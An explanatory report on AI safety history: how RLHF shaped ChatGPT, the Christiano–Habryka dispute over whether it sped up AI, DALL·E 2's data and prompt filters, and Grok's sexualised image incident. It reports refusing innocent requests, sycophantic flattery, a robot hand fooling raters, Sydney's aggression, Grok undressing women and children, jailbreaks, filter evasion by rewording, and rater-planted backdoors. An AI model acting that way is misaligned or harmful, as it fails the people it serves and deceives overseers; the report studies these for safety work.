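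The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that UBS relied on data from the analytics firm Similarweb, not OpenAI's own count. By February OpenAI was testing a $20 monthly subscription, and Microsoft was building the technology into its Office software and Bing, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

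### Usefulness, politeness and a free website

This growth may have occurred because the model followed instructions, gave fewer offensive answers, and was available to anyone on a free website. Greater underlying ability was not the reason. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year, and Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference between the models.

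InstructGPT had also been following instructions since January 2022 without causing a public sensation. By November, OpenAI had added training on conversations and a free chat page that required no programming. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, thought the conversational data had made a big difference. Schulman pointed out that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with the model.

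A free website was not enough to attract an audience like ChatGPT's. Meta had also put BlenderBot 3 and Galactica online free of charge that year, but both ran on less useful models and neither drew nearly as many users. ChatGPT's success probably depended on both the training and the website, and if so, the credit can't sensibly be divided between them. Leike admitted in the same interview that the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

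Politeness seems to have mattered less for attracting users. It may have helped to keep the product online, since ChatGPT refused many improper requests and was unlikely to insult an ordinary user by accident. Agarwal said that people had to use convoluted methods to make it say something bad, although she also called it quite easy to write prompts that got past its refusals. Users found many such prompts, including some that got it to write malware for stealing credit card details, but ChatGPT kept gaining users. Bing behaved worse a few months later and stayed online, although after Tay a company might reasonably have feared being forced to withdraw its chatbot.

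Only some of these changes were safeguards. The refusals and the Moderation API lowered the chance that a given request led to harm, but the free website increased exposure. Instruction following is harder to classify because it reduced accidental harm, such as invented facts in a summary, but also made the model more useful to someone with bad intentions. Contractors ranked each answer as a whole, so the same scores rewarded helpfulness, truth and politeness together.

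RLHF made models commercially deployable mainly by making them more useful, though it also gave some protection from embarrassment. OpenAI could have kept most of the commercial benefit by training for helpfulness alone, which it came close to doing with InstructGPT.

Reinforcement learning was also not the only way to get a usable chatbot. Raters preferred GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning alone to the raw model, even when the raw model had a good prompt. The fine-tuned model still won about a quarter of comparisons against InstructGPT. It was also the least toxic of the models tested, though Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because its answers were short or broken. Without RLHF, OpenAI or a rival could have sold a somewhat worse assistant built from demonstrations. There is a separate dispute over whether RLHF research brought the whole industry forward.

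### The limits of human feedback

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it listed several of the chatbot's faults and attributed some to its training. OpenAI said the chatbot was wordy partly because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. It stated falsehoods because reinforcement learning had no source of truth for checking answers, and training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

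*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such problems more systematically, separating those that better practice could reduce from those that any form of RLHF will have. The choice of raters belongs to the first group. OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, and other studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, although the cause was unclear. A malicious rater could also plant a hidden trigger in the model by rewarding bad behaviour whenever a certain phrase appeared.

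The deeper problem is that RLHF rewards what people approve of, even when they are wrong about what is good. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because the raters couldn't tell the difference on a flat screen. In another experiment, people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. This problem should get worse as models improve, because they will produce more work that people can't check.

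Language models can earn approval by sounding confident or by agreeing with the user, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Casper and colleagues found that RLHF had not eliminated it and sometimes made it worse, though they were unsure how much of it RLHF had caused. It was still a commercial problem in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively.

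RLHF has not stopped jailbreaks. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, Heaven reported, OpenAI was using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to its training data. Developers have since kept human feedback and added other safeguards, including more deliberate refusal training and separate classifiers such as those that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in 2026. Some attacks still succeed despite these safeguards, as the success rates that Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 show.

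## The dispute over whether human feedback research sped up AI

If RLHF helped make ChatGPT a success, the researchers who developed the technique for safety reasons may have sped up the technology that worried them. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, responded to this criticism in a January 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed in the comments. Both men gave figures, which are rough guesses but show where they disagree.

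### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it to choose the ones they rate highly. He expected this to work less well for powerful systems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could misbehave successfully. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so these problems didn't interest them. The remedies also had to build on a working version of the basic method.

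Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting there with feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving then built a team that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. The team's next paper made the method seem ready for production, and some members began applying it to products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

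He concedes that part of the plan went wrong. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and he was off by about a factor of 100 in size. He finds the most compelling argument against his work's impact to be that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that suited small models.

### Would someone else have done it?

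Christiano's main defence against the charge that RLHF sped up AI is that it was replaceable. He wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time, because imitation learning, such as supervised fine-tuning, worked nearly as well. OpenAI had sold a GPT-3.5 model tuned by imitation, text-davinci-002, followed by a version trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was trained to talk directly to users, was easy to access, and reached a public that didn't know how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

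He argued that as RLHF became more commercially valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it. He believed that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without prompting from safety researchers. He also thought holding the method back would have had a drawback, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and investment would have grown more abruptly once they noticed.

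Habryka thought RLHF had removed a bottleneck to commercialization, and said he had been telling safety researchers so for two years. He called it "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is an overstatement, since the underlying model had also improved and OpenAI had added conversational data. His better argument is that no capabilities-focused lab set up its own RLHF training between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, though it was closer to two and a half. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from the same group at OpenAI. He also discounted Schulman, who he said had safety motives and could probably have been dissuaded by Christiano from working on RLHF.

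Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about why earlier chatbots had failed. Habryka blamed the difficulty of stopping them from saying controversial things, and thought good supervised data for this would have been much more painful to produce. Christiano blamed weak models. The record of Tay, Luda and Galactica fits both explanations, because those systems were both weak and badly controlled. The InstructGPT experiments are more direct evidence, and they point to an answer between the two positions, since supervised tuning alone did better than the raw model but usually worse than RLHF.

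Habryka also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. By his account, they had said both that the work was valuable because it might well not happen without them and that it would not speed up commercial AI. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to arrive eventually, and that the point of doing it early was to start sooner on the next problem. His position is consistent, but it limits the benefit of the work as well as the harm. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without the safety researchers, they gained a year's head start on its problems and the industry gained up to a year's use of it. The head start was worth less than Christiano had hoped, because the methods he wanted to build on RLHF didn't work until models were much larger.

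### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research would have, and that RLHF accounted for most of this. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He took it partly as a claim about OpenAI's valuation, while Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, including money Google would redirect internally.

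Habryka then set out his reasoning. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products succeed:

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

$500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which Habryka thought was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

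Christiano had objected that if every important event gets a figure this large, the effects add up to far more than the total variation. The existence of OpenAI, Google's early reluctance to build larger language models, and Microsoft's willingness to invest all mattered too. He later withdrew part of this objection, because for independent causes it is the variances that add up, and a variance is the square of a typical deviation. If investment typically deviates from its expected level by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes of $10 billion each:

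100 × 10² = 10,000 = 100²

Each would explain only 1% of the variance. If Habryka's $50–125 billion is read as a typical deviation, ChatGPT's share of the variance falls from 8–20% to 0.6–4%, which makes his $10 billion figure easier to believe.

Another commenter thought the total was inflated. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000, each would have to hire about 55,000 people. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations would bring the total to $150 billion and raise the share represented by ChatGPT's $10 billion to nearly 7%.

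Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%. The two men still drew different conclusions about how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion, on Habryka's broad count | About $10 billion |
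| Effect of that money on AGI, per dollar | No adjustment given | 3–5 times that of other AI investment |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Small | At least half |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that a one-year rise would bring it forward by less than a week. Habryka expected the investment that followed ChatGPT to fund AGI much more directly than ordinary AI spending does. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's factor of 3 to 5 for this difference gives 3–10 weeks, which explains much of the gap between their estimates. The rest came from Habryka's view that the extra money would lead to lasting growth in investment, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

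However, ChatGPT sped up AI less if another release would soon have had the same effect. Christiano thought the public would have discovered what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would otherwise have caused the same rise, ChatGPT added only three and a half months of the extra money, or about $2.9 billion. By Christiano's conversion, that is a speedup of at most two days. His own estimate was 1–4 weeks, so he must have assumed that GPT-4 would not have fully replaced ChatGPT's effect, or included effects other than money.

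These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka and Christiano disagree more about RLHF itself. If RLHF caused at least half of ChatGPT's effect, as Habryka argued, it brought AGI forward by at least 4–8 weeks. In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He was judging his own record, and one person's contribution is smaller than a whole field's. Even so, the difference between their RLHF estimates is closer to tenfold than to the roughly fivefold difference for ChatGPT.

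Habryka's main worry was that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, an effect poorly measured in weeks of faster progress. He thought both companies were less careful than the existing AGI labs and that their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that huge companies often favour rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Christiano accepted that new entrants might matter more than timing, but he thought the stronger criticism of safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models at all.

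### Sydney as a natural experiment

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, seemed to provide the test that the argument needed. It used a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did, yet it behaved much worse. In a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, another LessWrong post, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern Branwen conjectured that Microsoft had received an early GPT-4 without OpenAI's RLHF data or training code, and had hurriedly tuned it on sample dialogues. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, said this matched some of his own suspicions.

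The conjecture rests on a known weakness of training by imitation. A model trained only on good dialogues sees few examples of recovering from bad ones. Once it produces a strange reply, that reply becomes part of the text it has to continue, which makes another strange reply more likely. RLHF penalises the model's own bad answers. Training by imitation alone would explain why Sydney did worst in long conversations. Sydney also sometimes repeated itself, as raw GPT models do. Gwern thought Microsoft had too little time to build its own RLHF system.

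In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on an early GPT-4. Gwern treated this as confirmation of the whole conjecture, but it establishes only which model Microsoft used. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased GPT-4 that had not had more training. That fits the conjecture, although the passages Gwern quotes don't specify what kind of training was missing. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering for the model at Microsoft, gave a long presentation in which she described fine-tuning with OpenAI and automated testing but never mentioned reinforcement learning.

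The closest thing to a denial that Bing's chatbot, Sydney, launched with RLHF is an ambiguous remark by Mikhail Parakhin, a senior manager on Bing. On 1 March 2023, he explained that Bing's new choice of conversation styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern took this as a hint that RLHF was new to the product, but Microsoft could equally have been adjusting RLHF it already had. In Communications of the ACM that year, the AI critic Gary Marcus suggested that Microsoft may have tried to apply an existing RLHF system to the newer model without success. If Marcus was right, Sydney is evidence that RLHF transfers badly between models and can't show what happens without RLHF.

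Habryka thought that if Gwern was right that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, Sydney showed what the next-best alternative could do. He called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Christiano agreed that Microsoft had probably not used RLHF but thought it had trained Sydney badly. He pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA also lacked RLHF but did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. He was comparing Sydney with supervised training on highly rated answers, which still depends on human judgment to pick them. On that view, human feedback could be essential to a good chatbot even if reinforcement learning is not.

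Later events partly contradicted each of them. Bing stayed on the market, so Sydney was viable in the ordinary commercial sense. But it needed the limits on conversation length at first, and by March Microsoft was using RLHF, as Habryka had predicted, though it may have done so earlier. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in its base model, its instructions and its access to live web searches, any of which could have affected its behaviour. At most, Sydney shows that hurried supervised tuning was not enough to make a powerful model behave well in long conversations.

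Gwern's more useful point was that Christiano's modest difference between the two GPT-3.5 models came from ordinary tasks, while a company deciding whether to launch cares about the worst outputs that hostile users can obtain. Two models that perform similarly on ordinary tasks can differ greatly in their worst outputs. Huyen (2023), in a guide for practitioners, similarly writes that supervised tuning makes a model "somewhat socially acceptable" and RLHF then makes it "customer-appropriate", though she adds that developers can skip either stage.

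In a 2024 post quoted by Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RLHF's reward model "just a vibe check" that scores how good an answer looks. This supports Christiano's claim that RLHF does little for the abilities that make AI dangerous. It is also compatible with Habryka's case, because answers that look good to people sell chatbots.

### What would settle the question

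The best evidence would be when firms with no ties to Christiano's group began using RLHF or something as good. Dates after ChatGPT's launch are weak evidence, because by then every firm had a successful product to copy. In July 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning leading models, and Meta used it for Llama 2, but both facts are consistent with either account. DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. That weakens Habryka's claim that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI, but DeepMind had ties to Christiano's group, since it had helped develop the method in 2017 and Irving worked on Sparrow. Google's LaMDA is a more independent case, because Google had made it safer without RLHF by January 2022.

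An experiment could settle how good the substitutes for RLHF were. Researchers would train two versions of one base model, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, spending the same amount on human labour for each, and have both ordinary and hostile users test them. Records of how Microsoft trained Sydney would show whether that case is relevant to the dispute. The large increase in AI investment in later years can't settle the dispute, because Christiano and Habryka both expected investment to grow.

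On present evidence, other labs would probably have developed RLHF or a substitute within a year or two anyway, since Google already had a partial substitute and DeepMind had a working version. That gap is too long to dismiss the acceleration as a matter of days. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is possible, but it depends on his guess about where the money went.

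## Image generators: data filtering, prompt filters and staged access

In April 2022, nearly eight months before ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. It was useful even without safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* reports that evaluators preferred it to its predecessor for photorealism in 88.8% of comparisons. That realism was also the main problem, because the system can produce convincing pornography, gore or fake photographs of politicians. OpenAI responded by filtering the training data, checking users' prompts and expanding access gradually.

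### Filtering the training data

DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned internet images. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images before training so that the model would have few examples of them to learn from. In its post on this work, OpenAI explained that it preferred to remove too much because engineers can teach a model new things later by training it on more data, but making it forget something is much harder.

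OpenAI had too many images to sort by hand, so it trained classifiers to filter them. Staff defined each category of unwanted image and collected a few hundred images that fit it and a few hundred that did not. To reduce false positives, people then labelled the images that a classifier flagged at a very sensitive setting, most of which were harmless. To find the images the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which known violations they tended to overlook, and searched the whole collection for similar images. The finished filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

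OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. When asked for explicit or violent material, the filtered version generally produced less of it, although the post gives no figures.

The filtered model also generated fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered one produced men almost exclusively. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. The company suggested that women appear in sexualised contexts more often online, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. If the two words were equally common before filtering, 86 uses of "woman" remained for every 94 of "man". This shift is much smaller than the near-disappearance of women from the "a ceo"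 images, so the word count probably understates the effect on some prompts.

OpenAI corrected the skew by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example is a collection that is half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and calculated the weight from its answer:

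weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. One that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, because they had all passed the filter, and reweighting would have no effect. A simpler classifier picks up only changes in frequency, such as pictures of women becoming rarer. Reweighting brought both "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original frequency.

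This removed the bias that the filter had added, but not the bias that came from the internet. Shortly before the July beta, OpenAI began to vary the people shown when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

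### Removing near-duplicates

Early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, which raised copyright questions and, if the image was someone's photograph, privacy questions. OpenAI gave a model 50,000 prompts from its training captions and found a few hundred true copies. Almost all were simple graphics that appeared many times in the data with small variations, such as the same clock showing different hours.

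Comparing every image with every other to find duplicates would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. OpenAI instead sorted the images into 1,024 groups of similar ones and searched only within each group, which found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test. Two duplicates placed in different groups by one sorting may be placed in the same group by another, so OpenAI repeated the sorting five times on different samples and found 97% of the pairs.

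Removing duplicates cut the training data by almost a quarter. OpenAI feared that this would damage the model, but evaluators slightly preferred images from the model trained without duplicates, and it copied nothing when OpenAI reran the 50,000 prompts. Like human feedback for language models, deduplication improved the product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use it whether or not it reduced legal risk.

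### Prompt filters and faces

Filtering the data cannot prevent every harmful picture. A fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe needs only faces, hands and money, and a model that could not draw those would be of little use. OpenAI therefore added filters that rejected text prompts and uploaded images if they appeared to break its rules on violent, adult, political and other content. It also limited how many pictures a user could generate at a time and had people review questionable ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*.

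OpenAI changed its rules on faces as it widened access. During the preview, it simply asked users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. By July it was rejecting attempts to depict public figures and uploads that contained realistic faces, and using other techniques to stop the model from producing real people's faces. In September it allowed users to upload realistic faces again, shortly before it opened the product to everyone.

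Prompt filters check the wording of a request, but different wordings can produce the same picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of "red liquid" instead of "blood". OpenAI added a classifier that checked the finished picture for sexual content. Its first version caught only 1.6% of a difficult set of 64 images, many of which were offensive only in a small area. OpenAI then cleaned the training examples, made new ones by pasting offensive patches into harmless pictures, and had the classifier check three parts of each image. The classifier then caught 78.1% of the set, and its false positive rate on another test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

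OpenAI also loosened the broad filters on DALL·E 3's training data and relied on narrower ones for the worst material. This gave OpenAI more training images and reduced the bias against women. It also meant that the model was trained on more sexual and violent imagery than under a stricter filter, and that safety depended more on checks that work only while OpenAI runs the system.

### From 200 users to everyone

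OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 in stages over seven months:

| Date in 2022 | Who could use it | Use that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 artists, researchers and trusted users | |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people each week | Over 3 million images so far |
| 20 July | Beta, with 1 million invitations over the following weeks | |
| September | Anyone, with no waiting list | Over 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day |
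| 3 November | Developers, for use in their own apps | Over 3 million users and 4 million images a day |

Sales also began at the July stage. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users received free credits each month, could buy about 460 more images for $15, and could sell the images they made. By November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), other companies could build the system into their products.

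OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that fewer than 0.05% of the images users had downloaded or shared publicly during the preview were flagged as possible violations. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or at most about 1.5 violations per 10,000 downloaded or shared images. The true rate was probably higher, since monitoring misses some violations, as users' flags did with BlenderBot 3.

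Use grew much faster than most safeguards improve. By September, daily use had grown about 28-fold from roughly 70,000 images a day (three million in about six weeks). To keep total harm constant, OpenAI would have had to cut the chance of harm per image by about 96%, while opening access from hand-picked users to anyone who signed up. OpenAI said in its July and September posts that the filters had become more accurate and more robust, but it gave no new violation rate.

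### Safety systems or competitors?

In September, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) said that learning from real use had improved its safety systems, "making wider availability possible". OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. It had linked access to safety before it removed the waitlist. In May, Jang wrote that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in the safety system.

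At its earlier pace of 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have taken 19 years to reach a million users. Between 20 July and the end of September, it added about 150,000 a week. Midjourney, a rival image generator, had opened its beta in mid-July, days before OpenAI's, and the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. VentureBeat reported that the waiting list ended amid a growing number of more accessible competitors.

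The dates are at least as consistent with competition as with better filters, and both were probably necessary. Selling an image generator that drew pornography on request would have embarrassed OpenAI in July 2022, with or without rivals. But if it had had no rivals, OpenAI would have had little reason to abandon the slow schedule it had set two months earlier, even with the filters. Without the filters, OpenAI would most plausibly have released DALL·E 2 later or on a smaller scale, while other companies were already filling the market.

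### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, so anyone with a suitable computer could run it. The release included a filter that blanked out sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing the code, and the company could not see their prompts or cut off their access. People used the model to make sexual images of celebrities within weeks, and by 2023 offenders were using it to make sexual images of children. The number of these images is unknown because people make them on private computers.

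If OpenAI had published DALL·E 2's weights, data filtering would have been the only safeguard left, and users could have retrained the model on the kinds of images OpenAI had removed.

OpenAI's caution also gave its competitor Stability a selling point. VentureBeat noted that on the day OpenAI ended its waiting list, a Stability executive published a post saying the company was "putting the open back in AI".

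### Grok's image editing

xAI's chatbot Grok shows the danger of releasing a weakly guarded image tool to a mass audience. xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Late that December, users of X began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results as public replies. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

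Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times. Two groups estimated how many were sexualised:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, by two AI models with some manual review | Random sample of 20,000, with AI assistance |
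| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million, women only | About 3 million, including men and children |

The center, a campaign group, counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its total includes many images that are legal in most places when the person consents. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. If the center classified the pictures correctly, the true figure could still be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error. On 15 January, 29% of those 101 pictures were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

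On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that this rule applied to paying users too. The company also promised to block such images, but only in places where they are illegal, according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website kept making sexual images in private.

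Indonesia and Malaysia quickly blocked Grok, and California and the British media regulator, Ofcom, soon opened investigations. Final decisions have taken much longer. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. By then the owner, renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the separate Grok app from generating pornography, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

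The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had filed three annual risk reports under that law without assessing Grok in any of them. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

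Missing safeguards did not keep this product off the market, and the incident may even have helped business in the short run. On 6 January, X's head of product said engagement was the highest in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images.

### The European ban

After Grok, the European Union made safeguards a legal condition of sale for systems that can produce such pictures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

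The ban extends beyond apps built for undressing people. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), it also covers systems that lack "reasonable and adequate safety measures" to reliably prevent such images, taking foreseeable misuse into account. It applies where a system can readily produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". A company with a general image generator must have working filters or stay out of the European market. Many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably fall outside the ban because they show no intimate parts.

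The effect on open models is less clear. If switching off a bundled filter is not a significant modification, a release like Stable Diffusion's could be illegal. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that campaigns on automated systems, argued before the law passed that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027.

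On that same day, nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy, according to Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. Most relied on checkboxes for users to confirm consent. When tested with an AI-generated picture of a person, none rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. At least two sent photographs to what they labelled as Qwen, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. The European Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps from spreading through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

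### Do filters help when an unfiltered tool exists?

Suppose a filter blocks B harmful requests, and a fraction s of them succeed on another tool instead. Then:

harmful images prevented = B × (1 − s)

If a filter blocks 1,000 requests, it prevents 900 images when 10% of those requests move to another generator, and 100 when 90% do. A critic of OpenAI's filters could argue that once Stable Diffusion became available in August 2022, nearly every blocked request moved to a competitor.

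Grok is the best evidence that a filter on a popular product does more than send users to other tools. Open image models and undressing sites had existed for years before December 2025, so anyone determined to make sexual deepfakes already could. If nearly everyone blocked by a filter turned to those alternatives, an easy tool on X would mostly have drawn people away from those sites. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections of sexual deepfakes on other websites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Much of the demand for Grok's images seems to have come from people who would type a sentence under a photograph but would not install software or visit a specialist site, and a filter on a popular product stops most of those people.

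The evidence is limited because the counts cover only public posts on X, so they miss anyone who moved to Grok's app or another site after the restrictions. Some of the fall may also have come from users losing interest as the novelty faded. Grok also published its pictures where the victims and their acquaintances could see them, which DALL·E did not do. Comparing visits to undressing sites before and after X's restrictions would show how many users moved.

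Whether DALL·E 2's filtered public release reduced harm depends on the alternative. If OpenAI had opened the model to millions of people without filters, casual users would probably have produced a great many abusive images, few of which they would otherwise have made with Stable Diffusion. Compared with that, the filters clearly reduced harm. Compared with keeping the small preview, the filtered release almost certainly added some harm, because use grew 28-fold and the filters were imperfect. The added harm was probably small, though, because by September 2022 anyone OpenAI refused could download a model that could produce the images they wanted.

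## Refusal training and the release of GPT-4 and its image input

DALL·E 2's prompt filters stopped requests before they reached the image model. Developers can also train a language model to refuse requests itself. OpenAI had left this for later when it built InstructGPT, which gave shoplifting tips when asked. By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, refusal training was a large part of how the company prepared for a launch. That September, it helped OpenAI release GPT-4's image input, which the company had held back for six months.

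### How a model learns to decline

Refusal training adapts RLHF by including refusals in the example answers and judgments of harm in the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected these judgments. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked which of two replies was less harmful. In separate conversations, they marked which reply was more helpful. A reward model trained on both sets of judgments favours answers that help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones.

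The crowdworkers also rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Anthropic's assistant therefore often avoided controversial questions, and one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. Where OpenAI's instructions to contractors were too vague, GPT-4 also sometimes refused innocent requests, and it sometimes gave advice on committing crimes.

To fix this, OpenAI added rewards based on written rules. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes a GPT-4 classifier that sorted each answer into one of several listed categories, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) gives a simplified scoring rule for requests that a model should refuse outright.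 A short apology with a statement of inability scores 7, each fault such as judgmental language lowers the score by a point, and a refusal that contains disallowed content scores 1.

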